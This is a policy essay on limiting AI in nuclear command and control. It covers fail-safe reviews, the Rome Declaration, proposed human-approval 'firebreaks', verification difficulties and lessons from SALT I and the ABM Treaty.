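In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own forces, which avoids the problem of inspection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review of the safeguards against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. In September 2026 it called on all nuclear-armed states to include AI in such reviews. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but AI may make both assumptions false.

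A state gains from a review even if its rivals do nothing, because finding a flaw in its own warning software makes an accidental war less likely and the state gives up no useful weapon. But the findings would probably be secret, so they would do little to reassure a rival. A review is also meant to prevent accidents, so it would not stop a government from deliberately using AI to hunt for another state's missiles.

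The Rome Declaration asks governments to act together. An assembly of Nobel laureates issued it at the Vatican's invitation on 16 July 2026, according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. The Arms Control Association says it appeals to governments, with help from AI developers and researchers, to avoid recklessly integrating AI into nuclear operations. The appeal has moral weight but binds no government.

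Kimball, who spoke at the assembly, has more detailed proposals. His main proposal is automated "firebreaks", which would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a person approved it. He would also forbid AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or picking new ones during a war. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* explains that the Arms Control Association is working with other organisations on a menu of such measures.

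A firebreak would work best at stopping a program from sending a launch order. It would protect less against a misleading warning, because the person approving the launch might believe it. It might also fail to stop a conventional strike from leading to nuclear war. For example, software could approve a strike on an air base because of the fighters there, without any data showing that nuclear bombs were stored nearby.

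There is also a military objection, which is that nuclear commanders need a system that always carries out a valid order, and any added lock could fail or be jammed by an enemy. The objection is strongest for a state that relies on launch on warning. Kimball answers that states should move away from prompt retaliation altogether, which would give people more time and make a short delay at the firebreak harmless. That would be a much larger concession than a promise about AI, and it is easier for a state that trusts its submarines to survive an attack.

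He also wants states to report regularly to a group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. States could easily falsify these reports, but preparing them would at least require a government to find out what AI its own forces were using.

### Is AI an easier subject than warheads?

Perry World House argued in November 2026 that agreement on AI may be easier to reach than agreement on warheads. Talks on warheads have stalled since New START expired, while worry about AI, including its civilian uses, has created momentum for cooperation. China is also far behind the United States and Russia in warheads but is one of the two leading powers in AI. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* likewise suggests that China and the United States could share their assessments of the threat from new military technologies, even though China won't discuss warhead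 numbers.

Perry World House disputes the usual objection that AI changes too fast for diplomats. It argues that the speed of AI research matters less than the speed at which armed forces can absorb it, which is slow enough for an agreement to apply to systems that will take years to come into routine use. This is more convincing for nuclear command, where most known American projects are at an early stage, than for the rest of the armed forces, since the Pentagon wants to give its personnel new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

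Private companies complicate agreements on limits, because they build the most advanced models and are not parties to treaties. But Perry World House sees an advantage in the companies' involvement, because some of their testing practices are already public and negotiators could refer to these without asking anyone to reveal a secret programme.

The loss of flexibility is a more serious obstacle. A state that doesn't yet know which uses of AI will matter has reason to avoid limits until it finds out. By then it may have built the systems and be even less willing to give them up. This helps explain why governments have promised to keep humans in control of the launch decision, which they understand, but have said little about surveillance or planning software.

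The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, doubts that China would keep a promise of human control, arguing that Beijing has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations (NIPP, 2026). The comparison is weak because breaking a trade agreement can make money, whereas a leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would be risking his own country. An American president could also keep a person in charge of launches whatever China did, and would lose little as long as American submarines could retaliate.

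Doubts about verification are much more reasonable for limits on AI that searches for missiles than for promises of human control. If one side stopped developing this AI and the other cheated, the side that complied could fall behind in a contest that affects whether its weapons would survive an attack. The limits that would do most to slow an arms race therefore need the strongest verification, but limits on software are especially hard to verify.

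### Limits in the middle of a race

Even limits that states can verify don't prove that a race has ended. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, lists SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, both from 1972, among the agreements that helped limit the growth of the superpowers' arsenals. SALT I included a five-year freeze on launchers for land-based and submarine missiles, and each side could count the other's launchers by satellite.

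But the freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so competition shifted to adding warheads. The United States was replacing older Minuteman missiles, which had one warhead each, with the Minuteman III, which carried three. By 1975 it had 550 of the new missiles, carrying 1,650 warheads instead of 550, without having added any silos. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s.

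The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was a more demanding promise. The United States and the Soviet Union were both building missile defences and agreed to keep them very small, which gave each side one less reason to want more warheads. The treaty lasted 30 years. An arms race can therefore continue in some weapons while countries accept real limits on others.

The same could happen today. Kimball proposes that the five largest nuclear powers freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. He counts fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China, including empty silos, and 96 for Britain and France together. Satellites could verify much of this freeze, but the United States could still load more than 1,300 stored warheads onto its existing missiles, and China could fill its empty silos. A promise that only people will decide to launch would restrict these countries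 even less, because they could keep it while competing to find each other's submarines, break into each other's networks and shorten each other's time to think.
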